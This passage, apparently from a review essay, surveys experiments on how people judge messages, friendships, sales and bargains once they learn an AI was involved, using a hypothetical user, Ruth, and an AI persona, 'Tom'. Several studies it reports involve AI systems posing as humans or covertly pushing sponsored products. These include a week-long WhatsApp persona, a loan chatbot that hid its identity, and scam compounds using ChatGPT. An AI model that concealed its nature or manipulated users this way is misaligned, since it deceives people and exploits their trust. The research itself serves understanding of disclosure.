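| The florist | 3.80 | 2.15 | 4.35 | 3.60 |

Dorigoni and Giardino emphasise that ChatGPT caused the steepest declines, but authenticity fell almost as much for the florist (1.65 points) as for ChatGPT (1.70). The difference is larger for respect (0.75 against 1.02), though their published test results imply that chance could easily have produced it. Only 40 people judged each author, so the study could also have missed a real difference of half a point.

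The florist is a hidden human writer, a comparison that the CDC and insurance experiments lacked. In this scenario, people seem to have minded mostly that Roberta had not written the words herself, and to have cared little who or what had. The result supports the idea that readers withdraw credit they had given for personal effort and feeling. However, Roberta only had the message drafted for her. She still paid for the flowers and remembered that Anna was in hospital.

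Participants knew that the researchers wanted a second rating, so they may have exaggerated the change. The people who learned that Roberta wrote the note provide a partial check on this. They raised their ratings of authenticity, which suggests that they had not been certain at first that she wrote it. But they lowered their ratings of respect slightly even though the news was good, so a drop of 0.2 points may come simply from rating the same note twice.

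In research on therapy, ratings also rose when readers learned that a human had written something. Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, reports an experiment by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain with 84 trainee clinical psychologists, who read three transcripts from human therapists and three from a version of ChatGPT. Without labels, the trainees rated the AI as more empathic, more professional and more accurate. When the labels were then swapped, they favoured the transcripts they believed were human. After learning the true authors, they rated the human therapists higher.

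A related comparison by Jain, Pareek and Carlbring suggests how such a reversal can happen. After readers learned who had written a set of mental health replies, their ratings of the human replies rose by 0.42 to 0.57 standard deviations, while their ratings of the AI replies hardly changed. However, trainee therapists have professional reasons to favour human therapists, and they were reading somebody else's session. Ruth also has no human correspondent to rate more highly when she learns about Tom.

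It may also matter whether people learn about the AI at the start or afterward. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences* (2024), people read personal stories and then said how their empathy for the narrator would change if an AI had written them all. On a scale from 1 (a lot less) to 4 (a lot more), readers who had been told nothing about AI averaged between 1.8 and 1.9. Readers who had known from the start that ChatGPT had written a story averaged about 2.2, a gap of around a third of a standard deviation. The study interprets this gap as a benefit of transparency, and it would fit a concealment penalty. But the uninformed readers were predicting how they would react to a reveal, and people don't always predict their reactions well.

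### Getting close to a stranger in fifteen minutes

Feeling close to someone involves more than approving of their messages, and it usually requires an exchange. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) used a psychological procedure designed to create closeness quickly. Over about 15 minutes, two strangers take turns answering questions and read each other's answers. Some questions were small talk, and others were "deep talk" about subjects like a most treasured memory. The 492 participants were university students in Germany.

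Real students, or Google's PaLM 2 model playing invented students, had written the partner's answers in advance, and random pauses made it look as though someone was typing them live. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each with more overlap than the last.

When all participants believed that their partner was human, closeness averaged 4.48 after deep talk with the AI and 3.85 after deep talk with a real student. Small talk produced no clear difference. Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to self-disclosure, because its answers contained more words about itself, its feelings and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. Learning later that the partner was an AI would then be especially damaging, because the confidences that brought people closer described memories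 and friendships that never existed.

Other participants had the same deep talk but believed from the start that their partner was an AI. They felt less close, averaging 3.72 against 4.17 for people who thought their partner was human (d ≈ 0.25), and their own answers were about 8% shorter. Because the partner's answers were fixed, this belief could affect only the participant's side of the conversation. People may have felt less close partly because they put less into the conversation.

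The paper's full title adds that the AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The published averages imply that both kinds of partner scored about 3.7 when labelled as an AI, so the AI's lead almost disappeared. But the direct test of whether the label changed that lead was not significant (p = 0.155), so a shift of this size could plausibly be chance. Closeness also still grew with a partner labelled as an AI, by about 1.0 points over the conversation, compared with about 1.2 with one labelled as human.

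Some 166 students in the experiment had talked to an AI believing it was a fellow student, and they learned the truth in an email two weeks after data collection ended. Those who took part in the first days waited nearly four months. All the closeness ratings were collected before that email, so they measure how well the illusion worked but not what happened to the closeness afterwards.

### A week with a friend who wasn't real

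The seven-day study in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* comes closest to Ruth's week with Tom. It tested whether an AI could build trust as romance scammers do, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic. Each of 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day, believing both were human. One was an AI that kept up a human persona throughout. The other was a university employee who had six hours of training and followed a similar plan for building rapport.

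At the end of the week, participants trusted the AI more than the human (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust, such as being able to confide in someone, and less certain for reliability. Participants had sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four).

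Those figures are based on 22 people, because 10 of the 32 who enrolled dropped out, so each person accounts for almost five percentage points. The partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, and some people may have had more use for the AI's productivity app than for the human's puzzle game. The human partners were doing a job, so the comparison also depends on how warm and how busy those particular employees were. The study is good evidence that an AI can pass as an attentive friend for a week, but much weaker evidence that AIs are better at this than people are.

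Participants answered the trust questions just before the debrief but not after it, so the study did not measure how far trust fell, though their comments give some idea. One participant had suspected that their partner was an AI because its answers were so kind, but had asked about it and accepted the reassurance. After the reveal, this participant wrote that they had really enjoyed the conversations and added, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

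Two features of the study would have made the discovery less upsetting. The partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so nobody thought a stranger had sought them out. The debrief also explained that an ethics board had approved the deception and that the research might help prevent fraud. A company that had deceived Ruth to get a questionnaire filled in could not justify it in this way.

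### Why the signs look obvious afterwards

In the first step of a two-step debrief, participants learned that one of their partners had been an AI and had to say which. Of the 22 participants, 20 chose correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Yet participants had trusted the AI more than their other partner, and nearly all of those who had doubted during the week that it was human had decided that it was.

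*Love, Lies, and Language Models* attributes this mainly to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that it was predictable or that one had foreseen it. On this account, people came to see oddities, which they had earlier ignored or explained away, as clear signs of a machine. The paper compares them to fraud victims, who often recognise warning signs only after discovering the deception.

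Some of this is surely right, but 20 correct answers do not demonstrate a bias. The participants had a much easier question than during the week, because they now knew that one partner was an AI and only had to decide which of the two seemed more like one. It was sensible to choose the partner who always had time, knew a great deal and was always kind. Their success shows that the chats contained clues, but people had no particular reason to look for them while making a friend.

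Hindsight bias distorts people's memory of what they believed. Suppose Ruth had said on Wednesday that there was a 5% chance Tom was a bot. If she remembered the next week having said 40%, her memory would have shifted towards the truth she now knew. To detect this, researchers would have to record people's suspicions during the conversations and then, after the reveal, ask them to recall those suspicions.

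Someone who remembers having half known that they were talking to an AI may feel foolish for carrying on, and friends who hear the story afterwards may wonder how anyone could have missed it. Both would be overestimating how obvious the truth was at the time. Users' claims that they "always knew" deserve caution for the same reason when they come after a reveal.

### When a date's messages come from an AI

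*Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes dating fraud in which workers used AI to polish and translate messages and to draft replies, and senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money. The paper is based on interviews with 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims, and with five victims of the scams. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day.

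Scam victims who later find out that an AI was involved learn of it as one detail of a fraud. One victim described resisting the scammer's investment tips for a long time, until the scammer began to talk of moving to the same city and building a life together. Losing the money and the imagined future would have hurt as much if he had typed every word himself. Even before chatbots, many of these messages were not personal. One former scam worker recalled copying and pasting from scripted dialogues. Researchers can't use such cases to separate reactions to the AI from reactions to the deception, which is so severe that the AI probably adds little.

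A more ordinary discovery is that a match who sincerely wants to meet has had a chatbot write his messages. The closest evidence concerns friends. ScienceBlog's *AI can help write a message to a friend* describes an experiment in which participants wrote to "Taylor" about something in their lives and received a reply. Some learned that Taylor had used an AI to get the tone right. They considered what Taylor did less appropriate than did participants who believed Taylor had written the reply alone, although the researchers had described every version of the reply as thoughtful.

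Recipients rarely suspect that AI helped write a message unless someone tells them. University of Michigan's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use* reports research by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar in which people who didn't know how a message was written assumed that a human had written it and formed a good impression of the sender, while those who knew about the AI judged the sender harshly. A dater who uses a chatbot to write messages is therefore likely to make a good impression at first, but risks being judged harshly if the recipient later finds out.

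These experiments may well understate the reaction in dating. Taylor is a friend, and a friend's message adds only a little to what the recipient already knows. Someone with a new match has little besides the messages to go on, and reads them for wit, patience and interest as much as for content. If an AI supplied those qualities, she has learned much less about the match than she thought. A first meeting would quickly show her what the match is like, so when she finds out should matter a good deal. Finding out before they meet might end things, while after several good dates the couple might only joke about it. None of the studies described here tested this.

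### Companion apps have a different kind of surprise

Users of companion apps already know that they are talking to an AI, but they can still learn something unwelcome about its purpose. For example, people who chatted with the companion Day knew that it imitated human behaviour, but Yun and colleagues told them only at the end about its strategies and the hidden instructions that made it seem human. Someone in this position might feel manipulated, but would not have to give up the belief that they had been talking to a person.

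People also have different expectations of an AI than of a human. In six studies with 3,341 people in total, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that support from an AI seemed more empathetic than people expected, which made it seem more effective. People also worried less about being judged after receiving support from an AI than from a human. Similarly, in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had wanted to confide in a human talked to an AI for five minutes instead. Their opinion of AI's emotional support rose to match the opinion that people who had chosen an AI held before their conversation.

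Neither group consisted of long-term companion users, but the direction of the results is still informative. People who know from the outset that they are talking to an AI expect little and are pleasantly surprised. Ruth expected a person's concern and has to lower her estimate of what she received, although the messages may have been just as good. The reduced fear of judgment could console her a little, since no stranger called Tom was forming an opinion of her, but a company now holds everything she told him.

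### Was the comfort real?

One answer is that the comfort was real whatever its source. Ruth felt less alone on the evening of her mother's operation, and nothing she learns afterwards can change that. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who talked about their feelings for 25 minutes benefited emotionally and psychologically, whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. If much of the good comes from putting a worry into words, Tom's identity had little to do with Ruth's comfort. Some people also feel comforted by a chatbot they know to be a chatbot, and their comfort can hardly depend on believing that a person cares.

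The opposing answer is that Ruth valued the exchange partly because she believed someone cared about her. Kleinert and colleagues draw on a distinction between concrete social needs, such as enjoyment, and symbolic ones, such as the feeling that someone genuinely cares. They think current AI can meet the first kind but can't truly meet the second, because knowing that another person shares and understands a feeling matters to people in its own right. Tom's question about the operation gave Ruth some relief, but it also led her to believe, falsely, that somebody in her new town was thinking about her family.

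People's choices suggest that they want more than well-written sympathy. In the four studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants preferred to receive empathy from a human, yet rated the AI's replies as better and felt more heard when they did choose the AI. Rubin and colleagues' participants were willing to wait considerably longer for a human reply even when an AI could answer at once.

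A defender of the first answer could reply that this preference is a prejudice that weakens with experience. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* offers some support for this, since its five-minute conversations shifted people's preferences for the future, even among those who had not wanted an AI. But those people knew what they were trying. Someone who comes to prefer a chatbot's sympathy in this way has decided that she can do without a human listener, whereas Ruth had no chance to decide.

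Much of the disagreement is about what "comfort" means. If it means the relief Ruth felt at the time, learning the truth later doesn't undo it. If it also includes lasting reassurance, such as her belief that she had made a friend she could call on next month, that reassurance depended on what Tom was and ends when she finds out. The second sense matters in practice because people plan around such reassurance. Someone who believes she has found a friend may turn down other invitations, and Ruth wasn't meeting anyone else on the evenings she spent writing to Tom.

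It is harder to say how Ruth will feel about the memory. In Dorigoni and Giardino's scenario, the authenticity rating of Anna's note fell by nearly half when ChatGPT turned out to have written it, but its rating for respect stayed above the midpoint, so people did not treat it as worthless. Roberta's thoughtfulness may account for some of the value they still saw in it. Ruth's messages had no one like Roberta behind them, so any value she still finds in them has to come from the words themselves and from what they did for her that week.

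## What changes in bargaining, sales and cooperation?

The result of a bargain is easier to value than a kind message. Suppose Ruth buys a lawnmower for $90, thinking she is haggling with Tom himself, a real person, and then learns that she dealt with his software agent. The mower still works, and she can look up what similar ones cost. But she may feel that she would have bargained differently with a machine. Most experiments on bargaining and selling test whether people bargain differently by telling them about the AI beforehand, so they measure a label effect. Very few tell people about the AI after they close a deal and then ask whether they still want it.

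### Three games for small sums of money

Economists use simple games to study how strangers deal with each other, and the players keep what they earn. One is the trust game, in which the experimenter triples whatever the first player sends to the second. In a short version, Ruth and Tom each start with $5, and Ruth can send Tom either $2 or nothing. If she sends the $2, Tom receives $6 and decides how much to return.

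In the ultimatum game, Ruth has $10 and offers Tom a share. If Tom accepts, they divide the money as she proposed, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. Tom would earn more by accepting even $1, so when he refuses, he gives up money to reject an unfair split. Ruth's offer reflects both her sense of fairness and her guess about what he would refuse.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get $5 each if both cooperate and $3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $8 and the other gets $1. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the same pair plays many rounds, each can reward or punish the other's last move, so cooperating can earn a player more than defecting.

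### When ChatGPT decides for the other player

The sums above come from *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), with $1 representing one unit of their experimental currency. They recruited 3,552 people, 2,905 of whom played these three games and two others. In the stag hunt, players earn the most if both cooperate ($8 each), but a player who cooperates alone gets only $1. In the coordination game, each player picks one of five planets, and both earn more if their picks match.

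In every pairing, ChatGPT could decide as a delegate for one player, who still received the money. The takeover was either random or chosen by that player. In the open versions, the other player made two choices, one to apply if a human had decided and one if ChatGPT had. In the hidden version, the other player made a single choice without knowing which had decided.

| Choice in the open versions | Towards a human | Towards ChatGPT |
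|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sent the $2 | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: returned, out of $6 | $2.55 | $2.35 |
| Ultimatum game: offered, out of $10 | $4.81 | $4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: smallest offer accepted | $4.12 | $4.17 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |

People treated ChatGPT a little worse in every row. Dvorak and colleagues combined the choices into an index of how far each person's decisions raise the players' payoffs. The index averaged 0.69 towards a human and 0.65 towards ChatGPT when the takeover was random (d of about 0.2), and 0.71 and 0.63 when the other player had chosen to delegate. Answering for both cases side by side may have encouraged people to treat them differently, but the choices affected real payments, so doing so could cost them money.

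Participants in the hidden version, who were unsure who had decided, behaved as if it were a human. The index was 0.71, no lower than for a known human. This is surprising because participants expected other people to delegate often. In the research on comforting messages, by contrast, people who suspected an AI found the replies colder. The difference may be that a game move has no tone to scrutinise, so a general suspicion doesn't lead people to suspect a particular counterpart.

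Players' caution towards a known AI was sometimes a mistake. ChatGPT always cooperated in the stag hunt, so a player who refused to cooperate with it earned $5 instead of $8. It also always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but a player who defected in that game gained $3 at the expense of the person ChatGPT was playing for. Caution was sensible in the trust game, where Dvorak and colleagues found that ChatGPT often sent money but returned little. Players got no feedback between games, so they couldn't have learned any of this by playing. ChatGPT's generosity raised average payoffs in several games even though people's choices became less generous.

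The experiment also suggests how people might discover that a counterpart is an AI. A separate group of 647 people tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. When they saw only the decisions, they did no better than guessing in most situations, and even in the prisoner's dilemma they were right just 56% of the time. They did better when they also saw written reasons, because ChatGPT's were more technical. Ruth is therefore more likely to recognize Tom's agent as an AI from how it explains its price than from the price itself.

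Participants delegated slightly more often when they could do it secretly (41% of decisions, against 38%). They also rated secret delegation as slightly more appropriate than open delegation (2.60 against 2.48 on a scale from 0 to 4). People asked about AI help with emails and posts had rated disclosure as important, so the disclosure norm may be weaker when someone delegates only a move in a game.

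### Cooperation over many rounds

The idea that disclosing that a partner is an AI reduces cooperation goes back to an experiment from before ChatGPT. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a human or a bot. According to Scientific American, the researchers told half of the nearly 700 volunteers the truth about their partner and misled the rest. Varying the label separately from the partner let the researchers distinguish how well the bot played from what people thought of bots.

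The bot was better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only while they believed it was human. Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* adds that people cooperated less with a declared bot than with a human, although the bot's strategy was better for both players.

Players remained prejudiced against the bot through fifty rounds of good behaviour. In a further experiment, the researchers told players that the data suggested people did better if they treated the bot as human, but this had no effect either. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call this a trade-off between transparency and efficiency, because disclosing the bot left both sides worse off. But the efficiency they measured depended on players staying deceived. A player who discovered the truth in round 30 might have stopped cooperating for the remaining 20, and that lost cooperation should be counted among the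 effects of hiding the bot.

Labelling a partner as an AI doesn't always change how people cooperate. In Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut's *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), players expected cooperation and cooperated in nearly half of all cases, whether their partner was labelled human or AI. In about a quarter of cases, they expected defection and defected. Players received only anonymous feedback on what their group had done, and the group's behaviour predicted cooperation better than the label did. People may penalise an AI less when they can't tell which partner did what.

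People might be slower to forgive an AI after a setback. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 young adults play 50 rounds against each of three opponents. The researchers described one as a human, one as a program following fixed rules and one as a large language model, but GPT-4 Turbo played all three. Participants cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the supposed human, 47.5% with the supposed program and 47.7% with the declared language model. They also took longer to decide when they thought they were facing a person.

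To study forgiveness, Jiang and colleagues measured how often the opponent cooperated between a breakdown and the return of mutual cooperation. This rate, which they called "trust restoration tolerance", averaged 0.44 for the supposed human and 0.36 for the declared language model. They interpret the difference as greater tolerance towards humans, but a higher rate may instead mean that participants needed more persuading to cooperate again.

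The participants' own offers of cooperation during those stretches are a more direct sign of forgiveness, and the label made no reliable overall difference to how often they made them (p = 0.30). With only 30 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It supports the finding that people cooperate somewhat less with a declared AI, but it is weak evidence that they take longer to forgive one.

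### Bargaining in a group of three

When three people bargain, they can choose whom to deal with as well as how generous to be. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied this in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, with 2,234 people from an American online panel. Each group of three had 12 points to divide. Any two players could settle the division by agreeing on a split and holding it for ten seconds, whether or not it gave the third player a share. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and lost all its value over two minutes. Groups played ten rounds, one of which determined each player's bonus.

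The screen described each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but all the players were human. Nobody could see their own label, so people labelled AI had no reason to bargain differently from anyone else. Their earnings therefore depended on how opponents treated someone they believed was an AI.

In groups that contained both labels, players labelled Human earned an average of £0.879 per round and players labelled AI earned £0.725, about 18% less (d = 0.44). The difference began with the opening offers. Players who faced one opponent of each kind offered the "Human" about 3.3 points and the "AI" about 2.5, while an equal split would have given everyone 4.

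Players labelled AI were also left out more often. Final agreements included them 83.5% of the time, against 88.2% for players labelled Human, and those labelled AI received less when they were included (£0.873 against £0.996). The total gap can be divided between these two causes:

loss from being left out = (0.882 − 0.835) × £0.93 ≈ £0.044

loss from worse terms = 0.86 × (£0.996 − £0.873) ≈ £0.106

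Here £0.93 is the payoff when included and 0.86 is the inclusion rate, both averaged across the two labels. Worse terms account for about 71% of the gap. Even when all three players accepted the split, those labelled AI earned about 12 pence less. Tom's agent might therefore get him into many deals but still earn him less than he would have earned by bargaining himself.

When players labelled "Human" had one "Human" and one "AI" opponent, they made 63% of their two-player deals with the "Human". They didn't clearly profit from this preference, since players kept about as many points with an "AI" partner (5.4) as with a "Human" one (5.3). The overall earnings gap didn't clearly narrow over the ten rounds either. As in the 2019 bot experiment, experience with a partner did little to change how people treated it.

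Half of the groups read that the AI players were independent agents. The others read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.160 per round under the first description and £0.148 under the second, so mentioning delegation barely narrowed it. Godazgar and colleagues then tested whether the two gaps were close enough to count as equal, treating about 7.1 pence as the smallest difference that would matter. Their 90% interval for the difference ran from −7.2 to 5.7 pence, just past that limit (p = 0.051), so delegation might still reduce the gap by a meaningful amount, though probably not by much more than 7.1 pence. The description also left players to infer that a person would keep the money, a fact that may matter more for what they feel they owe.

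People might offer an AI less because they expect it to settle for less, or because they think its side deserves less. Godazgar and colleagues can't separate these motives, but the difference would matter a lot after a late disclosure. If Ruth makes low offers to machines only as a tactic, she has little reason to resent the price when she learns about Tom's agent after buying the mower, though she may regret missing a chance to haggle. If she thinks people deserve more generosity than software does, she may feel that the agent obtained some of her $90 under false pretences.

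Participants in this experiment made the reverse of Ruth's discovery. After answering all the questions, they learned that every "AI" had been a person, so some found out that they had short-changed a human. About 9% had already doubted that the AI players were real AI systems. The researchers finished measuring before the debrief, so they didn't record whether anyone had second thoughts.

### Telling customers before, during or after a sale

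The best-known test of disclosure timing used real sales calls. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) analysed a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received a call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Leeuwis, in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, explains that the company called reliable borrowers near the end of a loan and offered them special renewal terms for 24 hours. The chatbot used a natural-sounding female voice, and 97% of customers didn't realise it was a machine.

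When a company's sales chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the conversation, purchases fell by 79.7%. Customers became curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was equally competent whether or not it disclosed what it was.

More than 56% of customers hung up when told they were talking to an AI, according to Leeuwis. If purchases fell to about 20% of their usual level and all came from the 44% who stayed on the line, those customers bought at a little under half the usual rate (20 ÷ 44 ≈ 0.45). So disclosure seems to have also made the customers who stayed less likely to buy. This rough calculation ignores hang-ups among customers who weren't told, and those who stayed may have been keener on a loan than average.

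The company also tested disclosure at two later points, after the conversation and after the purchase, as described in *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, the announcement of the study by its publisher, INFORMS. According to Leeuwis, a chatbot that identified itself after the customer had decided sold about as well as one that never did, while one that identified itself at the end of the call sold less. The 24-hour offer may explain the difference, because a customer who had not yet agreed could still hang up and let the offer lapse.

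Luo and colleagues conclude that late disclosure can reduce the damage, and Leeuwis advises companies to wait until the customer has decided. But disclosure after the decision will nearly always look harmless if companies judge it by sales alone, because someone who has already bought the loan counts as a sale however angry she is to learn about the chatbot. To measure her reaction, the company would have to track cancellations, complaints and whether she takes its next call.

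De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*, found an advantage in telling people early that they are dealing with a bot. In three studies, participants chatted with a working sales bot and were told it was a bot before the chat, during it or not at all. People with strong prejudices in favour of humans over other beings (which the researchers call speciesism) trusted the company less if the bot revealed itself during the chat, but not if they had known beforehand. People without such prejudices didn't lose trust in either case.

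The two results are compatible. Early disclosure hurts sales because it gives customers time to leave, but those who stay don't find out halfway through that they are talking to a bot. In the sales-bot studies, no disclosure came after the chat had ended, so they don't cover Ruth's situation.

De Cicco and colleagues also found that reminding participants they were chatting with a bot lowered their trust in the company, even when they already knew. So at least part of the apparent reaction to learning that a counterpart is an AI may come from being reminded of it. The loss of trust disappeared when the bot had a more sociable style. Style may therefore matter to a company as much as disclosure, though a sociable style could also make a later discovery more unpleasant for customers who had never been told.

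More recent field evidence suggests that the penalty for early disclosure varies widely. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform, where a voice chatbot called to offer loads. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot cut response rates by about 11%, a much smaller drop than the one in loan sales. Drivers were more likely to respond and to say they would take the job when the chatbot used interjections and filler words. Drivers who need work have more practical reason to hear out a caller than people being sold a loan, who are often looking for a reason to hang up.

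In *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), an AI that introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant did as well as human staff. The trial randomly assigned visitors on shopping, travel and other websites to different kinds of help. On the 20 sites with staffed chat, 11.26% of people who engaged with the AI went on to buy or book, compared with 11.20% of those who engaged with a human.

Every AI chat carried the same disclosure, so this trial, unlike the loan experiment, could not compare disclosed with undisclosed AI. The figures also cover only visitors who engaged with the chat, so they may leave out people who ignored it because they dislike chatbots. The trial also comes from the company that sells the AI. Still, if a disclosed AI can now sell as much as a person, sellers in such settings have less to gain from hiding one than the loan company had in 2019.

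### After the deal is done

Negotiation researchers sometimes deliberately hide the AI. In Zhu, Thain and colleagues' *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiating in a group could have an AI advise them, coach them or act as their delegate, without the other players knowing. The delegate made good proposals, which the others accepted and profited from. Zhu and colleagues hid the AI so that people would respond to the quality of each proposal rather than its source. They warn that the gains might "completely evaporate" if the other players knew about the AI, because those players could become defensive.

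That warning concerns disclosure before or during the negotiation. A player who learned afterwards would already have the money and could see that the hidden delegate had helped her. She might feel grateful, indifferent, or annoyed that nobody told her. The earlier sections give some reason to expect annoyance, since people judged a hidden AI more harshly than a disclosed one. But the insurance customers had suffered a bad outcome, so their reaction may not predict that of a player who did well.

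A shopping experiment comes closer to testing what happens when people learn something after the deal, although it revealed a hidden motive rather than a hidden AI. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or an AI chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to promote those books, 61% of the people using it picked one, compared with 22% of those using the search page.

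Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1, and about a third kept the book. The researchers then explained the purpose of the study, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people whom the AI had tried to persuade, and by 3.2 points among those for whom it had only listed sponsored books first. The share fell by 1.2 points among people who used the search page, which could be due to chance.

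A fall of 5 points from about 35% means that roughly one in seven of those who had wanted the book gave it up after learning about the sponsorship, while most still wanted it. The search group also learned about sponsorship and made the choice twice, but its choices changed less. This suggests that people were reacting to what the AI had done and not only to being asked again.

Some participants had been warned that the chatbot would promote certain books and had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout. Their share also fell by 5.0 points, so disclosing the promotion didn't prevent the drop. This seems to conflict with the CDC experiment, where an upfront notice prevented the loss of trust. But participants may not have absorbed the warning, since they did poorly when asked which books the AI had promoted. The two studies also measured different outcomes. Salvi and colleagues measured a choice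 about a book rather than trust, and someone can think less of a seller without giving up the purchase.

Very few experiments wait until negotiators have reached a deal to tell them that the other side was an AI. In the bargaining and cooperation games described here, players either knew whether their counterpart was labelled an AI while they were choosing, or didn't learn this while the researchers were still measuring. Like other label studies, these games can't show whether people who find out later would want to cancel, ask for their money back or refuse to deal again with the person or company the AI represented.

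Labels shown beforehand also change the deal itself. If Ruth had known about Tom's agent, she might have bargained the mower down to $75 or bought one elsewhere. After a late disclosure, the price is still $90 and only her opinion of it can change. The 18% gap in the bargaining game therefore does not measure the refund people would demand afterwards, and the 79.7% fall in loan sales does not measure the share of buyers who would cancel. Some customers who would have hung up on a chatbot may be content with a loan they have already decided they need, while others who would have bought from one that identified itself will resent having been fooled.

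## Do people still feel bound by what they owed?

Once Ruth has paid for the lawnmower, she owes Tom nothing more for it, but it is less clear what she owes him after a week of evening messages. She promised to fill in a questionnaire, and she may feel that she owes him a favour for so much free gardening advice. Suppose they had also agreed to split a bulk order of seedlings, and he had told her about his divorce and asked her not to repeat it. When she learns that Tom was an AI, she has to decide whether she should still keep her promise, return the favour, pay her fair share and keep the secret.

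Her answers may depend on who was using the AI. If a real Tom had it write for him, she could still let him down, short-change him or embarrass him. If a company invented Tom, someone still wants the questionnaire, but the divorce isn't real.

Nearly all the experiments on these obligations are label studies, so they show what people feel they owe a counterpart they knew was a machine. No experiment described here has participants take on an obligation to a supposed human and then learn, before they have to fulfill it, that they were dealing with an AI, so whether late disclosure cancels an obligation is untested.

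### Promises made to a machine

People mostly cooperate with an AI when they can talk to it before a game. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people at two British laboratories play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, most of them against GPT-5.2. Participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat, in 84% when they could chat once before each game, and in 85% when they could chat before every round. People who chatted with another human before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, though this gap was borderline significant and faded in later games.

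However, a purely selfish player also had good reason to keep her word. Breaking an agreement gained her 7 points in that round (37 instead of 30), but if the AI then defected for even one round, she lost at least 13 (17 or less instead of 30). There was always an 80% chance of another round, so the expected loss was at least 10.4 points.

Anwar and Georgalos report that players kept between 94% and 98% of their conditional promises to cooperate, such as an offer to cooperate for as long as the other player did, but carried out only half of their threats to punish. We can learn little about people from these rates, because they combine humans and the AI, and the AI made most of the promises. In the games with a single chat, the promise rate covers 441 conditional promises. Going by the published shares, people made only about 23 of them and GPT-5.2 made the rest. There is no comparable rate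 for games between humans, because they never made conditional promises to each other.

Keeping a promise is a better sign that people feel obligated when they won't deal with the same partner again. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds, knowing whether it was a human or an AI. They cooperated with an AI that acted fairly as much as with a human, but less with one that was selfish or always cooperated. The lower cooperation with the AI that always cooperated means people don't simply repay good treatment. The cooperation rates don't measure how many participants had promised anything.

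An earlier experiment, *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), studied commitments over repeated trials. When a partner proposed cooperation, committed to it and kept its word, about 60% to 80% of participants did the same, whether the partner was a human or an AI. People can evidently see an agreement with a machine as worth keeping, but they may do so because the machine is reliable rather than because they feel they owe it anything.

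A promise also normally gives somebody the right to insist on it or waive it. If the AI was acting for a real Tom, he could tell Ruth not to bother with the questionnaire. If it was acting for a company, only the company could claim that right, and Ruth never knowingly promised it anything. If it was acting for nobody, Ruth would disappoint no one by breaking her promise, although she might still keep it because she likes to be someone who keeps her word.

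### Favours, guilt and gratitude

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that Americans were much less willing to return a favour to an AI than to a human. In their trust game, the first player could end the game with 60 cents each or trust the second player to decide. The second player could choose $1.40 each, or $2 for herself and nothing for the first player. After being trusted, 75% of second players chose the even split when the first player was human, but only 34% did when it was an AI.

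Low expectations of the AI don't explain this. Participants had expected the AI to trust them about as often as a human would (83% and 79%), and by the time they chose, they knew it had trusted them. Karpus and colleagues call this algorithm exploitation, meaning that people take more advantage of a cooperative machine than of a cooperative person.

The first player in that game may have been hoping for $1.40 rather than doing a favour. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game in which the partner took a risk for the participant's sake and couldn't gain by it. The participant could then split $2 evenly or keep it all. Among participants with a human partner, 43% split the money, compared with 22% of those with an AI partner. Only about 50 people faced each kind of partner at that stage, so the true gap could be from about 3 to 39 percentage points.

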